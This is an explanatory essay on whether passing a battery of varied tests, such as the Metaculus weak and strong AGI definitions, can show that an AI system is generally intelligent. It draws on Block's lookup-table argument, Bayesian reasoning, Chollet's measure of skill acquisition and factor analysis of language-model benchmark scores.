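# Whether passing a set of narrow tests can show that an AI system is generally intelligent

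## Defining general intelligence by a list of tests

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do the wide range of mental work that people can do. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as translating text or recognising speech. AGI differs from narrow AI in its generality, which means competence across a wide range of tasks, including tasks for which nobody prepared the system. Researchers have pursued AGI since the field began, but they have not agreed on how to tell when a system has reached it. In some forecasting questions, public bets and research proposals, a single system counts as AGI if it passes several tests that have little in common, such as a school examination, a conversation with a suspicious judge and a video game.

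A battery is a fixed set of different tests used together to judge one system, and each test in it is a component test. Whether we can infer generality from a pass on a battery does not depend on which systems have passed which tests so far.

### Why forecasters use a list

A forecast about AGI is of little use unless people can later check whether it came true, and the ordinary meaning of the term does not settle that. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

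A written definition does not solve the problem by itself, because people can use the same definition and still disagree about whether a system meets it. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met that definition. Ajeya Cotra and others concerned with risks from AI disagreed, as Cotra recounted in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026.

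Forecasters therefore need an operationalization, a procedure that stands in for a vague concept and gives a definite answer. A battery of tests is one kind. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes others from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 forecasters in 2022. One tournament question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Bostrom's verdict would be definite, but it would rest on one person's interpretation of a vague concept. Substitution for labour is closer to what many people care about, though it could take years to become visible. A battery avoids both problems because the tests usually exist already, their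 scoring rules are public, and there is often a record of how well people do on them.

### The two Metaculus definitions

The best-known sets of tests come from Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. A Metaculus author who goes by Anthony (2020) opened the weaker of its two AGI questions on 18 January 2020, and it is now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The original text, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, concedes that AGI is hard to define precisely and explains that the author used tests to get "a definition that connects more closely with established benchmarks for various capabilities". A benchmark is a standard test with a published scoring method. The text adds that the list arguably sets a somewhat lower bar than a separate question about human-machine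 parity, so its author did not offer the list as a full equivalent of human intelligence.

On 23 August 2020, Metaculus followed with a harder list of tests in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Manifold's prediction market of the same name reproduces the list.

The weak definition (question 3479) requires a system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

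- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which, as *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* explains, means convincing judges that the human in the contest is the AI.
- It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a multiple-choice language test that calls for knowledge of the world. A typical item asks what "it" refers to in "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big".
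- It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions examination, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The strong definition (question 5121) requires four others, which at least some people can do:

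- It passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can exchange text, images and audio and the judges try hard to unmask the machine.
- Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- It answers questions across many fields, with at least 75% accuracy in every subject and a 90% mean, on a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built.
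- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, when only its first answer to each problem counts.

Both questions also require a single "unified" system rather than a set of specialised parts. The weak list limits preparation for two of its tests by capping the number of SAT exams in the training data and the hours of play, so passing those two is partly evidence about learning. The strong list has no such limits for question answering or programming. It also requires only one demonstration for the Turing test and the model car, so a single lucky run could decide the result. The strong tests are harder, but passing them is not necessarily better evidence of generality.

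### Sufficient, necessary, or both

People who cite a battery of tests may mean that passing it is sufficient for general intelligence, so that any system that passes is general, or at least very probably general. Many general systems can still fail such a battery. They may instead mean that passing is necessary, so that any system that fails is not general. Many narrow systems can still pass a battery of this kind.

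*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. They bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Both men treated eight successes as sufficient, agreeing that they would be "strong evidence" for the G in AGI. Eight successes could hardly be necessary, though. By the two men's own description, four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two call for expert ability, and four stretch the most proficient people alive, so a system that matched ordinary adults and ordinary experts at everything would manage only six.

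An earlier bet, read literally, sets a necessary condition for AGI rather than a sufficient one. In a Fortune article disputing Elon Musk's optimism about AGI, Marcus (2022) listed five benchmarks and wrote that AGI "would have to clear at least three" of them. By that condition, a system that passes only two is not AGI, but a system that passes three may or may not be.

Metaculus makes both claims by defining AGI as a system that satisfies the list. This definition cannot be wrong within the question, since anyone may stipulate what a word means for a forecast. It becomes an empirical claim when a reader takes the forecast date as the date general intelligence will arrive.

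Forecasters do not seem to accept that passing a set of tests makes a system generally intelligent. The XPT used a four-part battery consisting of a two-hour adversarial Turing test, broad question answering, interview-level programming and *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to Hadshar, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate shorter-range predictions) expected a system to pass it by 2060. In a later survey, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as full substitution for human labour. If every system that passed the battery were AGI in that sense, the chance of AGI by 2070 would be at least as high as the chance of a pass by then, which was at least 50%. A typical superforecaster therefore in effect gave a probability of at least about 37% that by 2070 a system would pass every test but no system would fully substitute for human labour.

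That figure is rough. A group's median forecasts can be inconsistent even if each person's forecasts are consistent, the survey offered no reward for accuracy, and Hadshar finds the forecasters inconsistent in other answers too. The survey's definition also covers cost and economic effect, so some of the gap may reflect doubts about whether AI will be cheap rather than whether it will be competent. Even so, a gap this large is hard to reconcile with the view that passing the battery and being AGI are the same thing.

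ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs it, warns that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, the AGI Society reports.

### What the tests measure

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the concept it is meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, divides the evidence for this into several kinds. Content validity depends on whether four tests come close to covering the range of tasks that "general" implies. Convergent evidence shows that scores on the battery correlate with other measures of broad competence, and discriminant evidence shows that they do not simply track something narrower, such as fluency in English. Predictive validity depends on whether passing predicts how well the system will do on work outside the list. Reliability, which means getting the same score on repeated testing,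 is necessary but does not establish any of these, because a test can give the same misleading answer every time.

A definition of AGI based on established benchmarks inherits their flaws. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in at least one area in nearly every paper, although about half of the papers discussed validity. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning their designers used whatever material was at hand.

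A benchmark can also measure a different ability from the one in its name. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined how 56 benchmarks rank the same models. BBQ's designers present it as a measure of social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. The score may therefore be measuring reasoning.

A larger problem than flaws in the individual tests is that even flawless tests of mathematics and programming would measure only those two skills. Concluding that a system is generally intelligent because it passes both requires separate support.

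A set of tests can pass a system that lacks broad competence or fail one that has it. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts from a careers-advice organisation, finds a risk of both in the strong Metaculus definition. Robotics lags behind other parts of AI, so a system able to do remote jobs or help with scientific research might fail because it can't assemble a model car. The definition also includes no test of carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote work. The same set of tests can have both faults, so showing that it is too hard in one respect doesn't answer the objection that it is too easy in another.

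Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* pays out if the system that settles the strong question is not AGI in the market creator's opinion. The price implied a 76% chance of this. Because the market had only seven traders and depends on one person's opinion, it is evidence that some people worry about a false pass, but very little evidence of how likely one is.

Whether a false pass or a false fail matters more depends on the consequences of each. According to *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, an unjustified fail in medical education means extra time and work for the student and the school, while an unjustified pass may in the worst case endanger patients. A false pass on an AGI test battery would make people expect abilities that the system lacks, and a false fail could leave them unprepared for abilities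 that it has.

### How the scores combine

The scoring rule shifts the balance between these errors. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* gives the standard distinction between conjunctive and compensatory scoring. Conjunctive scoring requires a pass on every component test. Compensatory scoring uses one combined score, such as an average, so strength on one test offsets weakness on another. The table gives scores for an imaginary system, with a pass mark of 75.

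| Component test | Score | Reaches 75? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 95 | Yes |
| Language | 92 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 93 | Yes |
| Video game | 40 | No |
| Mean of the four | 80 | Yes |

Under compensatory scoring the system passes, since its mean is 80. Under a conjunctive rule it fails because of the video game.

The conjunctive rule, which requires a pass on every test, seems to suit a claim of generality because a general system should have no large gaps in competence, and an average can hide them. But the rule can fail broadly competent systems. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the results are independent, it has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of passing all four and would have about a 43% chance of passing a battery of eight. According to the study of dental finals, compensatory scoring, which lets strong results offset weak ones, tends to be more reliable than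 conjunctive scoring.

*Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports results for 13 surgical trainees at eight simulated operations. Nine reached the overall pass mark, including all seven senior trainees, but only one trainee passed all eight operations. If trainees had been required to pass every operation, at least six of the seven seniors would have failed, and those would have been false fails unless most of the seniors were unfit to operate. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the same performances can lead to very different results under different pass rules.

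Many AGI batteries mix the two approaches. The Metaculus definitions require a system to pass all four of their tests, but the question-answering part of the strong definition requires both at least 75% in every subject and a mean of 90%. The bets by Marcus require a system to pass three of five tests or eight of ten, depending on the bet. A system can therefore fail a few tests completely and still meet the threshold, but passing the others by a wide margin doesn't count extra.

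Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an average over ten equally weighted mental abilities, so high scores on some can make up for low scores on others. The prediction market *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses this measure with a threshold above 95%. Even at that threshold, a system with perfect scores on nine abilities could pass with slightly more than half marks on the tenth. If the tenth were long-term memory, many people would hesitate to call that system general.

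### The case for a battery

The argument for using several tests is that engineers can easily build a specialized system to pass just one. Once a test has fixed rules and a score, they can look for a method that exploits its structure. A chess program, for example, searches through positions, and its skill at chess doesn't show whether it can read. Adding a different kind of test, such as a conversation, makes that method insufficient, because searching chess positions doesn't help a system converse. For each further test, the builders of a specialized system must find another method and fit it into the same system, while a broadly competent system needs no extra work. The more the tests differ, the more plausible it is that a system that passes them all does so through one broad ability.

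Incentives strengthen the argument because no company has an obvious commercial reason to build a machine just for Winograd schemas, SAT mathematics, *Montezuma's Revenge* and small talk. If a system could do all four, the most likely explanation would be that somebody had built it for much wider use and that it passed the tests as a by-product. People also reason this way about one another. A university expects an applicant with good marks in mathematics, history and a foreign language to cope with untested subjects.

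This is a good argument, and it explains why a list of four tests can persuade people whom no single test would. It shows that specialising for a battery is harder than specialising for one test, but the strength of the inference depends on how much harder. Marcus and Brundage suggest limiting tailoring to about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks per task. At that rate, ten tasks would take ten million dollars and about two person-years, which a large AI company could easily afford if it cared about the result. The argument from incentives has a similar weakness, since a famous battery gives developers a reason to tailor systems to it.

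Several kinds of evidence bear on how much harder it is. Theory can establish what any finite number of passes implies about tasks outside the list. Correlations between test scores can show whether AI systems that do well on one test also do well on very different ones, as the university assumes of its applicants. Experiments that train systems for particular tests can measure what it takes to build a specialist and how much of its skill carries over to other tasks. The most direct evidence comes from systems that passed a whole list of tests and were then given other tasks. All of this evidence concerns whether passing is enough to show general intelligence. Checking whether a general system *must* pass requires looking for broadly capable systems, or people, that fail.

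## What passing every test implies in theory

Passing all four tests in a battery does not logically imply anything about a system's performance on a fifth task. For any system that passes the four, we can describe another that gives the same answers on them and fails at everything else, perhaps because its builders stored those answers. We could not tell the two apart from their test results. The same argument applies to a battery of four hundred tests.

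The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) points out in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random has a minute chance of typing sensible replies throughout a conversation test, so even a perfect transcript doesn't entail an ability to converse. This is the philosopher David Hume's problem of induction, and it affects every inference from cases we have seen to cases we haven't. We still rely on such inferences, for example when we let people drive because they passed a driving test. The lack of a logical guarantee is therefore a weak objection to a battery of tests, and it is more useful to ask how much support a set of passes gives.

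### A machine that looks up its answers

In a well-known argument from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block claims that we could know all of a system's behaviour without being able to establish that it has intelligence, by which he means thought or reason. He describes a machine that could reply sensibly to anything a judge might say in an hour-long Turing test, not just to what the judge happens to say, but that in his view has no intelligence.

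There are only finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A huge team of programmers stores in the machine every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this until the hour is up. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every clever reply before the conversation began.

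One objection is that engineers design every AI system, so the same reasoning would credit them with any machine's intelligence. Block replies that the reasoning would not apply to a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems. Its makers would have made it intelligent, as parents help to make a child intelligent, but they would not have thought of its answers for it.

The argument still applies if other kinds of test are added to the conversation. Block points out that a movie camera can produce only finitely many different pictures in a given time, and that an intelligent being could have senses that are finite in the same way. In principle, programmers could list every possible sequence of sights and sounds in a table and store a response to each. A robot with that table could also play *Montezuma's Revenge* and assemble the model Ferrari.

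Block takes this to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. His conclusion is about intelligence, not generality in the sense of competence across tasks. A robot with a good stored response to every situation would be as broadly competent as a person, whether or not we considered it intelligent. A much smaller table that held only the answers to the tests would be a bigger problem for inferring generality from passing them.

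Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes even the comparison with a toaster. He argues that if cognitive scientists one day built a working computer model of a mind, an automatic procedure, rather than a person, could turn that program into a table with the same replies, much as programmers speed up a calculation by storing its results in advance. Anyone who credited the original program with mental states should then credit the table with them too. This argument weakens Block's verdict on the complete table, but it doesn't show that the small table is intelligent, because that table is useless at a fifth task however its makers produced it.

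### Whether such a table could exist

Block's table is far too big to build. He considers a rough estimate that there might be 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences. That would make 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. His main reply to this objection is that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

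That is a fair answer to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it has less force against someone who uses a test to find out about real machines. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot hold that Alan Turing, who proposed the conversation test, needed his claim to be true only in the actual world. A forecaster who relies on a battery of tests also needs their claim to be true only in the actual world.

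Shieber calculates how long a conversation must be to rule out a complete table in the actual world. He puts the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits. Each further bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so a store of that size runs out after about log₂(10²⁰⁰), or roughly 670, bits. English carries about one bit per letter, so this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) later gives a limit of 36.6 seconds for a store as large as the universe. The limit falls to 26.9 seconds if signals need time to cross the store, and to 18.0 seconds if capacity also depends on surface area rather than volume, as some work in physics implies.

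These limits apply only to a table that must contain an answer to any possible question. Shieber notes that the storage needed to answer a fixed set of questions grows in proportion to the length of the set. A file of answers to every published SAT mathematics paper would fit on a memory card. The physical argument therefore rules out memorized answers as a way to pass an open conversation with a judge who may ask anything, but not as a way to pass an examination whose questions the developers have seen.

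A machine could also pass without a complete table. Block observes that people misread sentences, lose interest and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a modest table with some tricks. His example is a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". The program was only about two hundred lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In practice, a machine that passed without being intelligent would probably rely on a similar mixture of stored material and tricks, which Shieber's limits don't rule out.

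### Tests as a sample of tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, set out the difference between doing well on a list and doing well in general. They begin with a set of tasks, possibly infinite, and a probability distribution Q over it. Q is the task distribution: the full range of tasks we care about, with a weight on each. On any task t, a system has a score f(t) between 0 and 1. Its generality G is its expected score on a task drawn from Q:

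G = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

A benchmark score B instead combines the scores on a fixed set of tasks, S, by a rule F that somebody has chosen beforehand:

B = F(f(t) for all t in S)

F might be an average. If a system must pass every test in the battery, F is 1 when it reaches the pass mark on all of them and 0 otherwise.

If a system scores perfectly on every task in S, its G is at least Q(S), the total weight of those tasks, because at worst it scores 0 on all the others. In an example from Dhar and colleagues, an engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter and builds a robot that excels at both but fails at polo. If the three sports have equal weight, the robot's G is about 0.67, but if polo has 90% of the weight, it is only 0.1. Four tests make up almost none of the weight of everything people do, so passing them guarantees almost no generality.

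Dhar and colleagues go on to argue that even a correct value of G is incomplete, so they also want to know how success varies with difficulty. Two systems could have the same average even if one failed only at the hardest tasks and the other only at trivial ones, and their averages would differ once the mix of tasks changed. Passing four tests barely reveals how success varies with difficulty.

We could conclude much more from four passes if the tests were drawn at random from Q. Shieber compares such testing to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region. If most of a large number of darts land on red, most of the board is probably red. Four darts are too few to show this, since at least three of them would land on red 31% of the time even if exactly half the board were red.

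Let p be the proportion of tasks, by weight, that a system would pass. The system then has a probability of pⁿ of passing n independent random tests. If it passes them all, we can reject any value of p for which pⁿ is below 0.05, because a system that weak would have had less than one chance in twenty of doing so. The smallest value we can't reject is 0.05^(1/n), so we can say with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of tasks.

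| Random tests, all passed | Highest failure rate we can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 57 | about 5% |

Passing four random tests would show only that the system fails fewer than 53% of tasks. The system might well be much better than that, but four tests are too few to show it. Passing eight tests out of ten, the threshold in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, would show little more, a failure rate below about 51%. To show a failure rate below 1%, a system would have to pass 299 tests in a row.

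An examination with hundreds of questions doesn't count as hundreds of tests, because all the questions come from one small region of Q. Testing a system on a thousand SAT problems gives a precise estimate of how well it does SAT problems, but leaves its skill at polo or at running a laboratory as uncertain as before.

### Why published tests are not random draws

The component tests of an AGI battery are not a random sample of all tasks, and there is no list of all tasks to sample from. The Metaculus author's preference for established benchmarks favours short tasks with definite answers over work such as running a year-long project, where success is hard to score and slow to observe. If the short tasks are easier for machines, the figures in the table overstate how well a machine that passes would do across all tasks.

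Publishing the tests creates a separate problem. Shieber's argument requires the judge to choose questions at random and keep them secret. A judge who keeps to subjects the program can handle produces what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", which may impress onlookers but gives no information about the program's general ability. A published battery can have the same result without any collusion, because developers can prepare for the known questions while the rest of Q goes untested.

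The bound in the table assumes that we chose the system before seeing its results, but the Metaculus questions concern the *first* system to pass, which will be the most successful of many candidates. A system that fails 53% of tasks has only about a 5% chance of passing four random tests. With twenty such systems whose results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass all four.

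Choosing questions deliberately can also make a test stronger. A judge who follows up a weak answer will usually find a fault sooner than one who asks questions without regard to earlier answers, and Shieber notes that this can in theory reduce the error rate dramatically. Judges in the two-hour adversarial Turing test can do this because they make up questions on the spot, which is an advantage over the other component tests. The Turing test still covers only what a judge can check by exchanging messages.

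### How far four passes should change our minds

A test doesn't have to be drawn at random to be good evidence that a system is general, but a general system must be much more likely to pass it than a system that isn't general. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a system is general, given its results, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the probability that a general system would get those results, divided by the probability that a system that isn't general would get them.

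Suppose we give a system a 10% chance of being general before it takes any tests, and that a general system passes each of four tests with probability 0.95, independently. A general system then passes all four with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. How likely a system that passes all four is to be general depends largely on how systems that aren't general pass the tests. The following figures are invented for illustration.

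| How systems that aren't general pass | Chance that such a system passes all four | Chance that a system which passed all four is general |
|---|---|---|
| Each test separately, with probability 0.3 | 0.8% | 92% |
| Each test separately, with probability 0.9, after training for it | 66% | 12% |
| All four together, with probability 0.3, by one shortcut | 30% | 23% |

The 92% is the share of passing systems that are general. Of all candidate systems, 10% are general and 81% of those pass, which makes about 8.1% of the total. The other 90% aren't general and only 0.81% of those pass, which makes about 0.7% of the total. Among the systems that pass, general ones therefore outnumber the others by about eleven to one. People seem to have this case in mind when they find a list of very different tests convincing.

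Training systems for the tests removes nearly all of the evidence that passing provides. If this training lets systems that aren't general pass each test with a probability of 0.9, passing all four tests raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to just 12%. Even if only one in ten of the systems that aren't general had this training, and the rest passed each test with a probability of 0.3, passing all four would leave the probability at about 55%.

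Adding more tests is a poor remedy. If training were this effective on every test, passing ten would give a 16% probability that the system is general, and it would need to pass about 85 before we could be 92% sure. The conjunctive rule would be absurd at that point, because a general system with a 95% chance of passing each test would have only about a 1% chance of passing all 85.

In the shortcut case, a pass on one test alone would raise the probability to 26%, slightly more than the 23% we get from passing all four. A shortcut that works on one test works on all of them, but a general system could still make a mistake on any one. When one shortcut is enough to pass every test in a battery, the extra tests add no evidence for generality and make a general system more likely to fail.

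Variety in a battery of tests helps show that a system is generally intelligent only if systems that aren't general are likely to fail each test, and passing one test doesn't make them much more likely to pass the others. Different subject matter doesn't guarantee either condition. Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics cover different subjects, but both consist of written questions with short answers, and a system trained on enough similar text might do well on both. That text would help much less in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to carry out long sequences of moves in response to what is on the screen. The game therefore adds more to the battery, provided nobody trains the system on it separately.

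Evidence about real systems can narrow down these pass rates, but the prior is harder to settle. In the most favourable row of the table, a person who began with a 10% chance that the system was general ends at 92%. Someone who began with 1% would end at about 50%, even using the same pass rates.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Training for a test matters so much in these calculations because a pass doesn't show how the system acquired the skill. François Chollet, the AI researcher whose ARC puzzles are the ancestors of ARC-AGI-3, bases a different definition of intelligence on this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill as they want, and the resulting score doesn't show how well the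 system would cope by itself with something new.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure takes account of the range of tasks, how far they differ from what the system has met before, what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. If two systems score 90% on the same examination, one after studying ten past papers and the other after studying ten million, a battery of tests would rate them equally. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent, provided it didn't begin with more relevant knowledge.

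*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes the change as a move from outcomes to processes. Block had already reached a related position by contrasting stored replies with mechanisms for learning. In practice, the change means we can't interpret a score without knowing about the system's training. The weak Metaculus definition's limits on SAT papers and hours of play are a rough attempt to account for that training. But the limit on papers doesn't cover other mathematics, so a system could meet it after training on every algebra textbook.

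Intelligence may involve more than efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay written as a dialogue, treats Chollet's definition as a good step. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our sprawling everyday idea of intelligence can be reduced to it. Patients have no reason to care that a doctor took twice as long as her classmates to qualify if she is now as good as any of them.

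Dhar and colleagues make a similar reply to approaches like Chollet's. They argue that what matters in practice is how dependably a system performs across the tasks people give it. In their view, intelligence may exist as an underlying property, but assuming that it does adds nothing useful to an evaluation. Their definition of G makes no reference to training, so a system that gained all its skill from large amounts of data can score as high as one that learned from a handful of examples. ARC Prize, which follows Chollet, disagrees, describing the automation of most economically valuable work as a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

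Timothy Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes many disputes over whether AI is intelligent to people using "intelligence" to mean different things, including performance and efficiency. This explains much of the disagreement here. A company that wants to know whether a system can do its accounts this year needs to know about performance, which Chollet's measure of efficiency would show only indirectly.

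The two views are harder to separate when tasks change. Developers can train a system only for tasks they foresee, or for tasks similar enough that the training carries over. Dhar and colleagues themselves defend generality partly because tasks drift over time. A system facing an unfamiliar task has to work it out from what it already knows and whatever experience it can get, and Chollet wants to measure this ability. A slow learner with very broad training might seldom meet such a task. If it met them often, its breadth would depend on how well it learned, and passing tests its developers had prepared it for would be weak evidence of its ability to learn.

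## Whether AI test scores rise and fall together

People who do well in one school subject tend to do well in others, so a university can judge applicants by a few marks. If AI test scores also rise and fall together, passing a few tests can help predict how a system will do on tasks that weren't tested. Researchers have checked whether they do by comparing the scores of many language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, on many benchmarks.

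### Why a few tests can stand for many abilities in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at rotating shapes in their heads, although the two tasks have little in common. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they show no such tendency. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of human tests at 0.45 to 0.50.

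Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, a statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores. It also reports that when psychologists build different sets of tests independently, the general factors they extract correlate above 0.95. The choice of tests therefore hardly matters, as long as they are varied. The factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health.

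These findings justify giving people a short battery of tests, but the results show only how someone is likely to do on other tests. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.5, someone in the top half on one test has a two-in-three chance of being in the top half on the other.

### How principal component analysis works

Researchers often measure the strength of a general factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most between test-takers.

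Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation. We rescale the scores on each test so that their average is 0 and their variance, a measure of how widely they spread, is 1. The three tests then have a total variance of 3. Next we multiply each person's three scores by three weights and add up the results, choosing the weights that make this sum vary most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could raise the variance just by using bigger weights. The resulting sum is the first principal component. We find the second in the same way from the variation left over after the first.

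If every pair of three standardized tests correlates at 0.5, the first component weights the tests equally and has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is two thirds of the total variance of 3. The table shows how this share changes with the correlations.

| Correlations among the three tests | First component's share of the variance | Weights on vocabulary, arithmetic, rotation |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 33% | No best choice |
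| All 0.5 | 67% | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Vocabulary with arithmetic 0.8, rotation with each of them 0.1 | 61% | 0.70, 0.70, 0.17 |
| All 1 | 100% | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |

When only vocabulary and arithmetic scores are correlated, the first principal component still accounts for 61% of the variance, even though vocabulary scores barely predict mental rotation scores. A large share for the first component therefore doesn't show that scores on all the tests rise and fall together.

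The share also depends on the number of tests. For n tests in which every pair has correlation r, it is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. At a correlation of 0.5, five tests give 60% and fifty tests give 51%, so the share will be larger in a study with a handful of benchmarks than in one with many, even if the correlations are identical.

A general factor describes differences among test-takers and doesn't measure how able any of them are. If three systems score 5%, 10% and 15% on every test, the first component explains all the variation, even though all three systems score poorly. Ilić and Gignac mention a proposal by Gignac and Eva Szodorai to define AGI as this pattern of positive correlations instead of as human-level ability. By that definition, a population of weak systems could exhibit AGI, which is not what forecasters mean by the term. In a battery of tests, the general factor is useful for estimating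 how well high scores on some tests predict high scores on others.

### A cause or a summary

Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about why the correlations exist. Spearman thought of the general factor as a kind of mental energy, which people have in different amounts and which every test draws on. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations could arise without any such thing, because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

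If a hundred small abilities varied independently from person to person, and each test used fifty of them picked at random, any two tests would share about twenty-five. That is half of what each test uses, so their scores would correlate at about 0.5. Principal component analysis would then find a strong first component in people's scores even though they had no general ability. Another alternative to general ability is that skills help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns history faster.

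Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, the statistical tendency of test scores to rise and fall together, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes this tendency. Thomson's followers accept a limited form of psychometric *g* but deny psychological *g*. A university admissions officer can ignore the dispute, because the tendency exists either way. The dispute matters more when someone tries to raise a few particular scores. If one capacity drives all the scores, then apart from memorised answers and tricks, the only way to raise them is to raise that capacity, which should also improve performance elsewhere. If each test draws on many small abilities, a developer can develop only the ones the tests use.

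### The general factor in language models

An early large study of language models, by Ilić and Gignac, appeared in its final version in 2024. They collected results for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near copies, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. By the bell-curve calculation above, a model in the top half on one of these tests has about a 76% chance of being in the top half on another, compared with roughly 67% for a person.

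The weak Metaculus definition includes both Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics, and their data allow a similar comparison. Scores on Winogrande, a much larger test in the style of Winograd schemas, correlated with scores on their five mathematics tests at between 0.47 and 0.73. Models that resolve ambiguous sentences well tend to be better at mathematics, but these correlations leave room for many exceptions.

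This factor is stronger than the human one partly because of the tests used. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, the 57-subject multiple-choice dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues that appears in the strong Metaculus definition. None tested spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. Many also had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations in tests of people. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the mean correlation fell to 0.63. That is still higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 they give for the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test.

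Ilić and Gignac left open whether the common factor in the models' scores was intelligence, and used the neutral term "artificial general ability". An intelligence test should pose problems that are new to the person taking it, and language models learn from so much text that few problems may be new to them. The factor might therefore reflect general *achievement*, meaning how much a model has absorbed, much as a school-leaving exam partly reflects how much a pupil has studied. This distinction is close to Chollet's between skill and the ability to acquire it. A correlation between scores can't show whether the factor is intelligence or achievement, because models that have absorbed more will do better on many tests at once.

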